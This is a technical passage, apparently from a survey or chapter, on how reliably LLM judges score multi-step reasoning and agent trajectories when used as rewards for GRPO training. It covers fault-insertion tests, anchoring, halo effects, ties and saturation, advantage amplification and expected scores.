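A judge with none of the biases described so far could still give an inaccurate reward because it missed an error in the reasoning. Most of the bias tests used short answers, which leave little to miss, but a trajectory may contain dozens of steps, and the judge has to follow all of them.

### Why a trajectory is harder to judge than an answer

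According to *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), judging a chain of reasoning usually takes more ability than judging an answer, because the judge must check the intermediate steps as well as the conclusion. If a model can't tell whether the answer is right, there is little reason to trust its opinion of the policy's reasoning. The judge in Jia and colleagues' 2026 training run had this problem because its prompt did not include the correct answer.

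A judge is also more likely to make a mistake somewhere in a longer solution. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark built from attempts at very hard math problems, human graders labeled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, or about nine steps per solution. Suppose a judge wrongly faults one correct step in twenty, and that these mistakes are independent. It will then find fault with 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%, of the nine-step solutions that are entirely correct. A more lenient judge would reject fewer correct solutions but miss more real errors.

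In the usual test, the judge reads a solution with numbered steps and identifies the first wrong one. Researchers score correct and flawed solutions separately, as in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), which measures how often the judge accepts a fully correct solution and how often it finds the error in a flawed one. A judge that accepts everything would score 100% on the correct solutions and 0% on the flawed ones.

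The graders for *Hard2Verify* marked 780 steps as wrong. Errors tended to appear mid-solution, after a few correct steps. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but produced only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72, so a judge that skims its work will see many correct steps and could miss the errors.

Some faults are omissions, which are harder to see than false statements. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives examples that annotators found in solutions by leading models. Claude Sonnet 4 found the right pair of numbers by trial, reported that some alternatives had failed, and claimed that no other pair would work. GPT-5 simplified an expression without addressing the case where a denominator is zero. Solutions by o4-mini were often so terse that the annotators had trouble telling whether the method was valid. A judge has the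 same difficulty when deciding whether a skipped step is a gap or just too obvious to write down.

Agent records can be even longer. Some in *TRAIL* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in such records, exceed the maximum input length of the models tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best as of May 2025, with a combined accuracy of 11%, but current models may do much better.

### Damaging a good trajectory on purpose

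Researchers can test what a judge misses by inserting a known fault into a correct trajectory and checking whether the judge detects it. This needs no human labels, because the researchers already know what is wrong.

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, proposes nine kinds of damage for the records of agents that call software tools:

| What the program does to the record | Example or detail |
|---|---|
| Changes the value of an argument | Reverses a word or shifts a number |
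| Swaps one tool for another | Uses a tool from elsewhere in the same record |
| Inserts a call to an invented tool | Places it between two real steps |
| Removes a required argument | The call is now incomplete |
| Adds a meaningless argument | The rest of the call stays the same |
| Deletes an intermediate step | Never the final step |
| Alters a tool's result | The call itself stays the same |
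| Ends the record early | Cuts it at the midpoint |
| Repeats steps | Makes the record longer but no better |

The judge compares the intact record with the damaged one, in both orders, and picks the one it considers better. KC defines a separate measure for each of several weaknesses. Argument accuracy is how often the judge prefers the intact record when the damaged one has a wrong or missing argument. Hallucination detection is how often it does so when the damaged record includes an invented tool. Trajectory-length bias is how often the judge prefers the record with repeated steps.

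However, KC reports no results for agents. The paper tests only one judge, a compressed version of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, on ordinary text in four languages, with ten original answers in each. Excluding ties, the judge preferred the intact answer in 81.5% of English comparisons and 66.0% of Swahili ones. *BabelJudge* therefore proposes a way to test trajectory judges but provides no evidence yet about how good they are. Even a strong result would be weak evidence about pointwise scoring, because a judge that sees both versions can spot the fault by comparing them.

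Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, ran such a test on single trajectories from a simulated customer-support desk. A correct run has six steps: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, refund or escalate, and reply. A program changed one step and replayed the run so the tool results matched the altered calls. This produced 300 faulty trajectories, which Mohammadi mixed with 100 clean ones. The main judge was Qwen2.5-14B, with the desk's written procedure in its prompt and an instruction to check every step.

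| Fault | Does it change the final reply? | Flagged, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 50 |
| Reads the policy for a product that doesn't exist | No | 50 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 50 |
| Refunds an unauthorized amount | No | 50 |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | Yes | 48 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 9 |

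The judge flagged none of the clean runs. It did very well for a small model on the first five faults, but it nearly always missed the invented promises. One reply claimed that the agent had canceled a subscription, although no subscription appears in the record. The judge went through all six steps, found the procedure correct, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. Eight of its nine successes involved the same sentence, an apology with a voucher, and it caught only one of the 42 cases that used the other three.

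This is the clearest measurement here of a judge accepting a fluent but false statement, though it rests on four sentences and one model. The result looks much worse than that of Yin and colleagues, whose judges nearly always rejected neatly formatted wrong solutions, but those judges were shown a correct solution alongside the wrong one.

Mohammadi's results also show why a high detection rate can mean nothing. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 297 of the 300 faulty trajectories and all 100 clean ones. To expose this, Mohammadi compares each damaged trajectory with the original it came from:

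paired discrimination = share of damaged trajectories flagged − share of their originals flagged

This measure is about zero for Llama. It is also useful for GRPO, because an error that the judge flags in every attempt at a problem doesn't change any attempt's advantage.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5-14B handle 60 cases, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13, all early stops. As a step-checking judge, the same model flagged only 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same session. In the cases it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written something that sounded like a resolution. None of the planted early stops took this form, though 13 cases is a small sample.

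*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on sequences of tool calls written by GPT-5.4 and four open models. Each judge rated the choice of tools, the arguments, the order, and the coverage of the request as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a program that had a correct sequence supplied the reference scores. On the hardest requests, when the judges had no correct sequence to consult, all six did about equally well. Their agreement with the program ranged from 69% to 73% on the weakest model's work and from 83% to 85% on the work they judged best.

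Verma and colleagues conclude that task difficulty sets a ceiling that a stronger judge can't raise. Their prompt is another possible explanation. It made full marks the default, and judges that mostly give full marks will score similarly whatever their ability. Lowering the default to 0.5 raised agreement by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest models but by no more than one point for the other three. The prompt therefore seems to explain part of the convergence, mainly where the work was poor.

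Judges' agreement with human labels is not much more encouraging. *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.432 for a panel of three judges on records of tool use, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### What a visible answer does to the judge

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* describes a bias called fallacy oversight, in which a judge ignores faulty reasoning because the result is right. In its example, two responses conclude that 3.8 is greater than 3.11, one because 0.8 is greater than 0.11 and the other because 3.8 has fewer digits. The second reason is faulty because the same rule would make 3.1 greater than 3.11.

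Right answers usually come with better reasoning, so a judge that relies on the answer will often be correct. It will fail on right answers from faulty reasoning, the trajectories researchers added the judge to catch. Relying on the answer is also redundant in a reward, because the answer reward already contains that information.

The judge's instructions affect how much it considers beyond the outcome. In a second experiment, Mohammadi showed Qwen2.5-14B every step but told it to report a fault only if the final reply gave it a reason to. It still flagged all 100 refunds that were unauthorized or unchecked, but only 32 of the 50 lookups of nonexistent products and 6 of the 50 uses of the wrong tool. It had caught every case of both these last two kinds when told to check each step. The holistic prompt from Jia and colleagues covers both the steps and the outcome.

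Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, removed the final answer from each trajectory before a judge scored the reasoning, and told the judge to disregard whether the answer was correct. But the prompt included the correct answer, and reasoning usually shows which option the model is going to choose, so the judge could often work out whether the model had been right. The judge gave higher scores to trajectories with correct answers on all six benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores measure something real. The scores may do so, but a judge that only marked down reasoning toward the wrong option would produce the same pattern.

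A better test would score the same trajectory with the correct answer shown, hidden, and replaced by a wrong one. Verma and colleagues ran a similar test, using their correct sequences of tool calls as references. On hard requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the program was 84.6% without a reference, 78.9% with the correct one, and 78.9% with one from an unrelated task. They call this effect anchoring. But if Gemini had measured the work against an unrelated task, its agreement should have fallen much further, so having any reference may have made it stricter. QwQ-32B, another judge, agreed with the program about as often with the wrong reference as with none.

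Someone else's verdict can have a similar effect. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges inspected the same database migration and both confirmed that all 200 rows had moved. One judge's prompt also contained a false warning from a supposed expert, and that judge failed the run with a score of 0.70. The other gave it 0.99.

### Several scores or one impression?

Separate scores for qualities such as logic and clarity can give more detail than a single score, but not if the judge's overall impression determines them all. Psychologists call this influence the *halo effect*.

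Romanou and colleagues may have found an example of this when they used GPT-5 Thinking to grade Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning on multiple-choice questions. In one reply, the judge gave scores from 0 to 100 for logical coherence, completeness of steps, clarity, and justification of the answer, and then a score for overall quality. Every pair of scores correlated at 0.9 or higher, and the overall score correlated with each of the others at 0.94 or higher, so they kept only the overall score.

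The 0.94 correlation adds little to the case for a halo effect. If four scores have equal variance and correlate with each other at 0.9, their plain average correlates with each of them at √((1 + 3 × 0.9) / 4), or about 0.96. The 0.9 correlation between supposedly separate qualities still needs an explanation.

These qualities may really vary together. A model that misunderstands a hard question is likely to contradict itself, skip steps and justify its answer badly, while on an easy question it does everything well, so pooling easy and hard questions strengthens the correlations. The criteria also overlap, because a missing step makes the reasoning less complete and means the next step doesn't follow from the one before.

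A halo probably also accounts for some of the pattern, though the correlations can't show how much. The judge's score for coherence is already in the reply when it produces the other scores, so it could influence them. Clarity and logic should also differ fairly often, since a wrong derivation can be easy to follow. And if each score had its own random error, the errors would weaken the correlations, so without a halo the underlying qualities would have to be correlated even more strongly than 0.9.

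To test whether a judge distinguishes coherence from clarity, researchers could damage one at a time in copies of a clear, complete derivation. Reversing an inequality in the middle of one copy would break the logic but leave the prose as clear as before. In another copy, they could muddle the wording without changing the mathematics. A judge that distinguishes the two qualities should mainly lower its coherence score for the first copy and its clarity score for the second.

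*Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (2026) uses this design for agents that predict stock prices. The researchers took 60 intact records and made six damaged versions of each, corrupting only one of the six scored dimensions in each version. Three judges then scored all 420 records. The researchers wanted to check that judges notice each fault, but a drop in the scores for the other five dimensions would indicate a halo effect.

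Two other checks would take less effort. Asking for each score in a separate call would stop earlier scores from influencing later ones, though the same general impression might still affect every score. Calculating the correlations only among attempts at the same question would remove differences in difficulty and match the comparison GRPO makes.

A specific question can get information from a judge that its overall verdict lacks. Mohammadi's 8B judge flagged almost every trajectory, so its verdicts were useless for telling faulty trajectories from sound ones, but it correctly identified the faulty step in 222 of the 297 faulty trajectories it flagged.

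### Judging problems with pictures

Some judges of image problems, like the one in Jia and colleagues' 2026 experiment, receive only text, so they can't catch a policy that misreads a diagram and then reasons consistently from its misreading. Giving the judge the image may not solve this, because the judge may not use it.

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 judges that accept images. Each judge scored a response from 1 to 10, then scored it again after a change to the image, the question, or both. The benchmark has 1,804 samples and nine kinds of change. Four of them, such as minor visual alterations or an added caption, should leave the score alone. The other five remove or replace something the judge needs, so the score should fall. For these, the measure is

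(original score − new score) / (original score − 1)

with any rise counted as zero. A fall from 9 to 1 gives 100%, and a fall from 9 to 7.5 gives about 19%. The table shows the average for some of the judges, all using their reasoning modes, and for the whole set.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Black image and no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2% | 95.5% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.0% | 95.9% | 91.7% |
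| o3 | 27.6% | 33.7% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.2% | 29.6% | 20.0% |
| All judges | 28.7% | 51.6% | 54.7% |

GPT-5.1 barely lowered its scores even when it had neither the picture nor the question and could assess only how the response read. General ability doesn't explain the differences, since o3 and GPT-5.1 are both strong reasoning models. Nearly every judge detected when the question was replaced by an unrelated one, and scores fell by 97.6% on average. The judges were much better at comparing text with other text than with a picture.

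A judge might treat a black image as a technical fault and score the response leniently. To test this, Lee and colleagues let three judges decline to score. GPT-5 mini declined in 17.2% of cases, Qwen3-VL-8B in 26.1% and LLaVA-Critic-7B in 6.5%. When they did score a response, all three penalized missing information even less than before, perhaps because they had declined the cases they would otherwise have marked down. Letting the judges decline helped with some cases but did not make them check the rest.

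An unrelated picture is also a much more obvious mismatch than a policy's typical mistake, such as reading a south pole as a north pole. Judges that miss the unrelated picture will probably miss these mistakes too, and Gemini and Claude might miss them despite their good results.

Better instructions help some judges. Lee and colleagues had three judges break the task into criteria, inspect the question, image and response separately, then combine the findings. The average score across all nine tests rose from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini. LLaVA-Critic-7B, which was trained specifically to judge, improved only from 0.647 to 0.653, and a simpler instruction to check all three inputs lowered its score to 0.600.

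## How many trajectories can one score tell apart?

A judge can mention a flaw in its feedback on a trajectory and still give that trajectory the same score as the other attempts at the problem. GRPO gives equal advantages to trajectories with equal rewards, so the flaw then has no effect on training. A judge that often does this is coarse, even if its scale allows many decimal places.

### Ties and saturation

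The *tie rate* is the share of trajectory pairs within a group that receive identical rewards. Suppose a judge gives 0.8 to 80% of trajectories and 1.0 to the rest, each independently of the others. Two trajectories tie if both get 0.8 or both get 1.0, so the expected tie rate is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. In a group of eight, all the trajectories tie with a probability of 0.8⁸ + 0.2⁸, or about 17%, and the judge then contributes nothing. In another 34% of groups, exactly one trajectory gets 1.0 and the other seven tie.

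An answer reward has the same tie rate on a problem that the policy solves 80% of the time. This judge can still help, because it may separate trajectories that get the same answer reward. If half the answers are right and the judge's scores are independent of correctness, the sum of the two rewards has four possible values and the tie rate falls to 34%. The judge adds less as its scores of 1.0 match the right answers more closely.

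Real scores are not independent, since attempts at an easy problem all tend to be good. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that, for medical and scientific questions, between 9% and 20% of the variation in a rubric-based reward lay between answers to the same question, depending on the field and the group size. The rest lay between questions, and GRPO discards it. A judge's scores can therefore look well spread over a whole dataset while most groups contain very little variation.

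*Saturation* means that a judge gives nearly the same score to most trajectories, usually near the top of its scale. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe this in machine translation, where judges scoring one translation at a time often gave full marks to translations of clearly different quality. They also tested judges on difficult Chinese–English passages, pairing an expert's translation with the best of four from a weak model. DeepSeek-R1 scored the expert's version higher in 47.2% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 51.3%. In the remaining pairs, about half, the score gave GRPO either no preference or the wrong one, assuming the expert's version really was better. Because ties count as failures in this test, figures near 50% don't mean that the judges were guessing.

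### Near-ties

A near-tie can be worse than an exact tie, because the division by the group's standard deviation enlarges whatever difference is left.

Suppose seven trajectories get the same score and the eighth gets a score lower by d. The group mean is then d/8 below the score of the seven, and the standard deviation is d√7/8. The advantage of the eighth is

−(7d/8) / (d√7/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

and each of the others gets 1/√7, or about +0.38. The gap d has canceled out, so a trivial difference affects the policy as strongly as a large one:

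| Scores | With the division: the seven / the eighth | Without it: the seven / the eighth |
|---|---|---|
| Seven at 0.80, one at 0.79 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.001 / −0.009 |
| Seven at 0.8, one at 0.7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.013 / −0.088 |
| Seven at 0.8, one at 0.2 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.075 / −0.525 |

More generally, the average squared advantage is 1 in every group that isn't entirely tied. Eight equally good trajectories whose scores differ only through judge noise therefore affect the policy as strongly, in total, as eight that differ in quality. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) states that noise in a single response's score damages GRPO's advantages when it is large relative to the true differences within the group. If one trajectory's true score is 0.05 higher than another's, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the judge will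 put the two in the wrong order 36% of the time.

An answer reward mostly avoids this problem. In a group of eight with some right and some wrong answers, the standard deviation is 0.33 if one answer is right and 0.5 if four are, so the divisor varies little between groups. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper about training recommendation models, proves that for such rewards the scaling stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant. It then considers a reward equal to the share of people who named the recommended item. If one recommendation in a group matches an item that only one person in 40 named, and the others match nothing, that recommendation gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item.

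The practical damage varied. With this averaged reward, one model's training diverged after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence, which measures how far its behavior has moved from a reference model's, rose from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained normally once the method also controlled for length. The paper therefore presents the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

When a judge's score is added to an answer reward, small differences between the judge's scores matter most in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong. If four of eight answers are right, the standard deviation of the rewards is around 0.5, so a difference of 0.1 between two of the judge's scores changes the gap between their advantages by only about 0.2. Groups where every answer is right become common as the policy improves. A policy that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all eight answers right in 43% of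 its groups, and one that solves it 95% of the time does so in 66%. Small differences between the judge's scores therefore have more influence late in training, when the trajectories may also be harder to tell apart.

### Dropping groups and changing the division

One way to handle ties is to discard groups in which every reward is equal and sample other problems to fill the batch. This stops the tied groups from diluting the update, but it can't recover a distinction that the judge failed to make.

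Filtering out groups with uniform scores also does nothing about near-ties, and adding a judge weakens the filter. Eight correct answers all get the same score under the answer reward alone, so the filter drops the group. If a judge scores them between 0.79 and 0.81, the filter keeps the group, and dividing by the standard deviation scales those small differences up to the same spread as in any other group. A better filter would drop any group whose scores vary no more than the judge's own noise, which requires measuring that noise first.

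Another option is to subtract the group mean and leave out the division. A gap of 0.6 then counts six times as much as a gap of 0.1, as the last column of the table above shows. Exact ties remain, and the judge's range now matters. A judge that only uses scores from 0.7 to 0.9 can move the reward by at most 0.2, while the answer check can move it by 1. Giving the judge more weight would compensate for that, but would increase its noise by the same factor.

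A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This keeps the overall size of updates steady while giving small advantages to groups whose rewards differ little. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, a model trained on the averaged reward kept improving with this batch-level scale. But at two billion parameters, scaling by group gave better results for both the averaged reward and a 0/1 reward. The paper's main method uses the 0/1 reward with the group scale, which cannot distort the advantages much when rewards are 0 or 1. There is a good mathematical reason to distrust the group's standard deviation when rewards are fractional, but the evidence that replacing it improves training is mixed.

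### A saturated judge in training

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, trained a policy with a prompted judge that saturated almost completely. Their method, TraceLift, divides each problem between two models. The policy acts as a planner and writes only the reasoning. A second model, the executor, reads the problem and the reasoning and then writes the program or answer, which a checker tests. Training changes the planner but never the executor. The reward is

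R = 0.5 · v + 0.5 · m · u

where v is 1 if the executor's output passes and 0 otherwise, and m is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the reasoning. The last term, u, is the *uplift*: the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it. In the main setting, Han and colleagues estimate each rate from three attempts.

Suppose the executor solves a problem in one of three attempts on its own and in all three with the planner's reasoning. The uplift is 2/3. If the output passes, reasoning with a quality score of 0.9 earns 0.8, and reasoning with a score of 0.3 earns 0.6. Reasoning that makes no difference to the executor earns nothing for its quality. If the reasoning lowers the executor's success rate, a higher quality score increases the penalty, so polished but misleading reasoning earns a lower reward than clumsy misleading reasoning.

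Han and colleagues prove a short lemma about what happens if m comes from a judge that gives every trajectory in the group the same score c. Let q_i be the executor's chance of success with trajectory i, and q₀ its chance with no reasoning. The expected reward is then

0.5(1 + c) · q_i − 0.5c · q₀

The second term is the same for the whole group, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. The first term is the chance of success multiplied by a positive constant. The judge therefore adds no ranking of its own, and the policy learns what it would have learned from success alone.

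They also claim that a nearly constant score behaves in approximately the same way. This is true when the executor's success varies within the group, but not when it is the same for every trajectory. If all eight trajectories succeed with the same positive uplift, the judge's scores alone determine the advantages, even when nearly all the scores are at the maximum. For example, if the judge gives seven trajectories 1.0 and one 0.9, the trajectory with 0.9 gets an advantage of −2.65.

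To test a prompted judge, Han and colleagues replaced their usual scorer with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave it the same rubric and asked for an overall score. It gave full marks to 573 of 600 logged trajectories (95.5%), and its mean score was 0.990. If the scores were independent, all eight trajectories would get full marks in about 69% of groups of eight. The trajectories probably didn't deserve such high scores, since the executor produced a working program only about half the time on the test problems when given plans from policies trained in this setting. The executor may have caused some of those failures, though.

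Their usual scorer is a model trained on 6,000 groups, each with a good piece of reasoning about a problem and several copies in which a language model had planted an error. The scorer learned to reproduce rubric scores and to rank the good version above the damaged ones. On 299 held-out groups of math problems, it gave good reasoning an average of 0.93 and damaged reasoning 0.27, and it ranked the good version first in 96.3% of groups. The held-out errors came from the same procedure as the training errors, so the scorer may be less reliable on mistakes that a policy makes on its own.

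They compared several rewards on code problems, with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy. The figures give the percentage of problems solved across four benchmarks:

| Reward | Solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.49 |
| Success only | 52.28 |
| Success, plus the prompted judge's score × uplift | 51.54 |
| Success, plus the trained score without uplift | 51.55 |
| Trained score × uplift, without success | 52.69 |
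| Success, plus the trained score × uplift (TraceLift) | 54.89 |

The prompted judge did 0.7 points worse than success alone. The lemma would predict about the same result for both, and the difference is too small to interpret. When Han and colleagues varied the number of executor attempts behind the uplift estimate, one attempt gave 53.75, three gave 54.89 and five gave 53.18. They suggest that averaging over five attempts smooths away useful contrasts, but variation of about a point between runs could also explain the pattern. The gap of more than 3 points between the prompted judge and the trained scorer is more convincing.

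The comparison doesn't show that prompting always leads to saturation. The judge was a small model from 2024, no larger than the policy, and it was given only the planner's reasoning. A prompted model also produced the rubric scores in the training data, where its average scores for damaged math reasoning ranged from 0.23 to 0.37, depending on the error. That model had access to the final answer, though, and the errors were deliberate.

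A scorer that spreads its scores isn't enough either. The trained score without uplift is the closest thing in the table to adding a judge's score to an answer reward, and it did no better than the saturated judge. According to Han and colleagues, reasoning can be coherent and satisfy the rubric while leaving out the one constraint the executor needs. The uplift term catches this omission, but it needs extra runs of the executor for each trajectory and a way to check the results, so it can't help with open-ended tasks that have no checkable answer.

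### True or false, or a mark out of ten?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested whether finer verdicts train better policies. Each medical or scientific question had its own rubric, and the judge normally checked one criterion per call, giving either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. The reward was the weighted share of the criteria that the response satisfied, rather than a holistic score.

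They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, using GRPO with groups of eight. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger gpt-oss-20b. Two policies, two judges and two fields gave eight settings. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded each trained policy on two test sets, for a total of 16 comparisons.

They measured both the tie rate and the share of uniform groups, in which every response gets the same score. The two can differ widely. In their example, six responses get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. Of the 28 pairs, 15 (53.6%) tie, but the group is not uniform. GRPO would assign advantages of about +0.47, −0.28 and −2.56, so the policy would still learn from the group, mainly to avoid the worst response.

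True/false verdicts left 26% to 38% of pairs tied and 3% to 8% of groups uniform. So few groups were uniform because a rubric combines several verdicts into one reward. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the share of uniform groups in seven.

Policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of the 16 comparisons, which could easily happen by chance. They scored higher in 7 of 8 comparisons with gpt-oss-20b as the judge, but in only 3 of 8 with the 3B judge. The 7 of 8 is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because each policy was evaluated on two tests. Even with the stronger judge, the average gain was about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, though one policy's score rose from 0.557 to 0.589 on a test of research questions. In a further trial with a 7B policy and a 7B judge, ratings did better on three of four tests.

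Ratings helped training most when gpt-oss-20b was the judge, even though its measured accuracy fell. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the judges' verdicts with the combined verdicts of three stronger models. Switching to ratings lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy in all four of its settings and raised the 3B judge's accuracy in three of four.

Part of this mismatch may come from how accuracy is measured. A true/false verdict scores 1 if it matches the majority of the three models and 0 if it doesn't. A rating loses 0.1 for each point it differs from their average, so a judge that always gives 7 where the average is 8 scores 0.9. The two accuracy scores measure different things, so a small drop from one to the other means little. Accuracy over all criteria also doesn't show whether a judge ranks eight responses to one question correctly, which is what GRPO needs. A judge that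 is always one point too harsh would lose accuracy without changing any advantage, as long as no rating reaches the end of the scale.

### Critique order and batching

Jia and colleagues' judge writes its feedback before its score. Zhang and colleagues tested judges that gave a true/false verdict after a critique, before a critique, or without one. Giving the verdict before the critique produced the best policy, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 comparisons, including all eight with the 3B judge. Their explanation is that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it.

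That could explain why verdict-first beats critique-first, but not why it also tended to beat a bare verdict, since a critique written after the verdict can't influence it. That second difference must come from the instructions or from chance. Perhaps a judge gives a different verdict when told to justify it.

The same experiment gives a reason not to treat the tie rate as a measure of how good a reward is. These are the medical results for Qwen3-1.7B with gpt-oss-20b as the judge:

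| Judge's output | Tied pairs | Uniform groups | Score on HealthBench | Score on RaR-Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, then verdict | 34.8% | 6.2% | 0.261 | 0.321 |
| Verdict, then critique | 36.2% | 8.4% | 0.261 | 0.325 |
| Verdict only | 69.4% | 38.8% | 0.262 | 0.323 |

The bare verdict doubled the tie rate and made more than a third of the groups useless, yet the policy it trained was as good as the others. The tie figures come from the first 80 steps of a single run, which may have been unusual, while the policy scores average several runs. But the 3B judge shows a similar pattern, with more ties in its verdict-first rewards than in its critique-first rewards in all four settings, and better policies trained on the verdict-first rewards.

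With a weak judge, it may be better to leave two responses tied than to separate them badly, because a false distinction trains the policy on an error, which GRPO may magnify, while a tie only loses the information from that comparison.

Batching, in which the judge checks all the criteria in one call, requires fewer calls but usually did worse. It gave the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons and increased the share of uniform groups in all eight settings. The worst results came from the 3B judge on scientific answers, where tied pairs rose from 32.5% to 57.0% for one policy and from 26.3% to 63.6% for the other. With batching, this judge also accepted more criteria at every position in the list, especially near the beginning and the middle, and a judge that accepts nearly everything will produce many ties. The changes were much smaller for gpt-oss-20b.

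A holistic judge also considers many qualities in one call, so it may be lenient in the same way, particularly if it is a small model. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy on holistic scores.

### Does a finer scale help?

Scoring trajectories from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10 doesn't help tell them apart if the judge keeps giving the same few scores.

Zhang and colleagues did use one overall score, though not as a training reward. They sampled between 4 and 40 responses to each question from an untrained policy and had a judge give each response a whole number from 0 to 100. The judge's prompt included the question's rubric, described six points on the scale, and told the judge to use the full range. They kept the response with the highest score, or the earliest one if several tied. A larger model then graded the chosen response criterion by criterion. It beat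 an ordinary single response in all 32 settings, and the average gain grew from 7.8 points with 4 candidates to 17.2 with 40.

If the judges had given most responses their top score, the method would have kept picking the first one, and the gain could not have grown like this. So a holistic score doesn't have to saturate. But these judges had an easier task than many reward judges do. They had a rubric for every question, and the responses came from fairly weak policies and probably varied a good deal in quality.

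*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested how the number of levels affects ties, where a judge gives two responses the same score. Each judge scored two responses to a prompt separately, first from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 99. On the finer scale, GPT-4o's tie rate rose from 17% to 20%, while the rate for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 35% to 24%. The finer scale didn't reduce ties for GPT-4o, presumably because the model favored a few familiar numbers.

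### Using the judge's probabilities

A judge's written score leaves out much of what the model has computed. Before a language model writes a number, it assigns a probability to every number it could write. The usual method takes the most likely one and ignores the rest. The alternative is the *expected score*, which weights each possible score by its probability:

expected score = Σ s · P(s)

Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to two trajectories:

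| | P(7) | P(8) | P(9) | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 8 | 8.2 |
| Trajectory B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 8 | 7.8 |

A and B get the same written score, but the judge gives more probability to higher scores for A and to lower scores for B, so A has the higher expected score. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves more generally that taking the most likely score can erase the difference between two assessments, while an expected score can preserve it.

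Wang and colleagues tested both methods with four judges on two collections of response pairs in which people had marked the better response. They gave one point for choosing that response and half a point for a tie. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When judges scored responses separately and gave no explanation first, it raised accuracy on one collection from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama. The gains were larger on that collection's reasoning questions, at 7.7 and 17.1 percentage points.

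Nearly all of the improvement came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and a tie counts as 50% correct. On those pairs, the expected score was correct 72% of the time, which accounts for 0.17 × 22, or 3.7 points, of the 4-point gain. The probabilities GPT-4o assigned to the possible scores therefore contained some information about which response was better, and that information is lost when only the most likely score is kept.

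The method works less well if the judge writes an explanation before scoring. After the judge has argued for one view, its probabilities concentrate on a single score, so the expected score is close to the most likely one. For GPT-4o, writing an explanation first cut the average standard deviation of the scores from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. With expected scores, the judges were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. This fits with Zhang and colleagues' finding that verdicts work better before critiques, but it counts against a prompt like Jia and colleagues', which asks for feedback first. The four judges date from 2024 or earlier, and Wang and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before they answer. The probabilities of such models may be even more concentrated by the time they write the score.

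Wang and colleagues did not use expected scores in reinforcement learning either. Expected scores almost never tie exactly, so under GRPO, groups whose scores used to be identical would now produce full-size advantages. If the judge were right about 72% of the pairs it had previously tied, the other 28% would push the policy the wrong way, and dividing by the group's standard deviation would amplify those errors along with the correct distinctions. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch would keep both small.

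## What is lost when every step shares one score?

A judge that ranked eight trajectories perfectly would still give each one only a single score. GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every token in the trajectory, so when a trajectory scores well, training reinforces its wrong steps along with the right ones.

### One wrong step among five

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a problem, each with five steps, and the judge's score for each attempt is exactly the share of its steps that are right.

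| Steps 1 to 5 | Score | Advantage of every step |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, wrong, right, right | 0.8 | +1.34 |
| right, right, wrong, wrong, right | 0.6 | +0.45 |
| wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| wrong, wrong, right, wrong, wrong | 0.2 | −1.34 |

Although the judge has made no mistakes, the wrong third step in the best attempt gets +1.34, the same as the four right steps, and the only right step in the worst attempt gets −1.34. Across the group, wrong third steps average +0.89 and right ones average −0.89, so this update pushes the policy toward getting the third step wrong.

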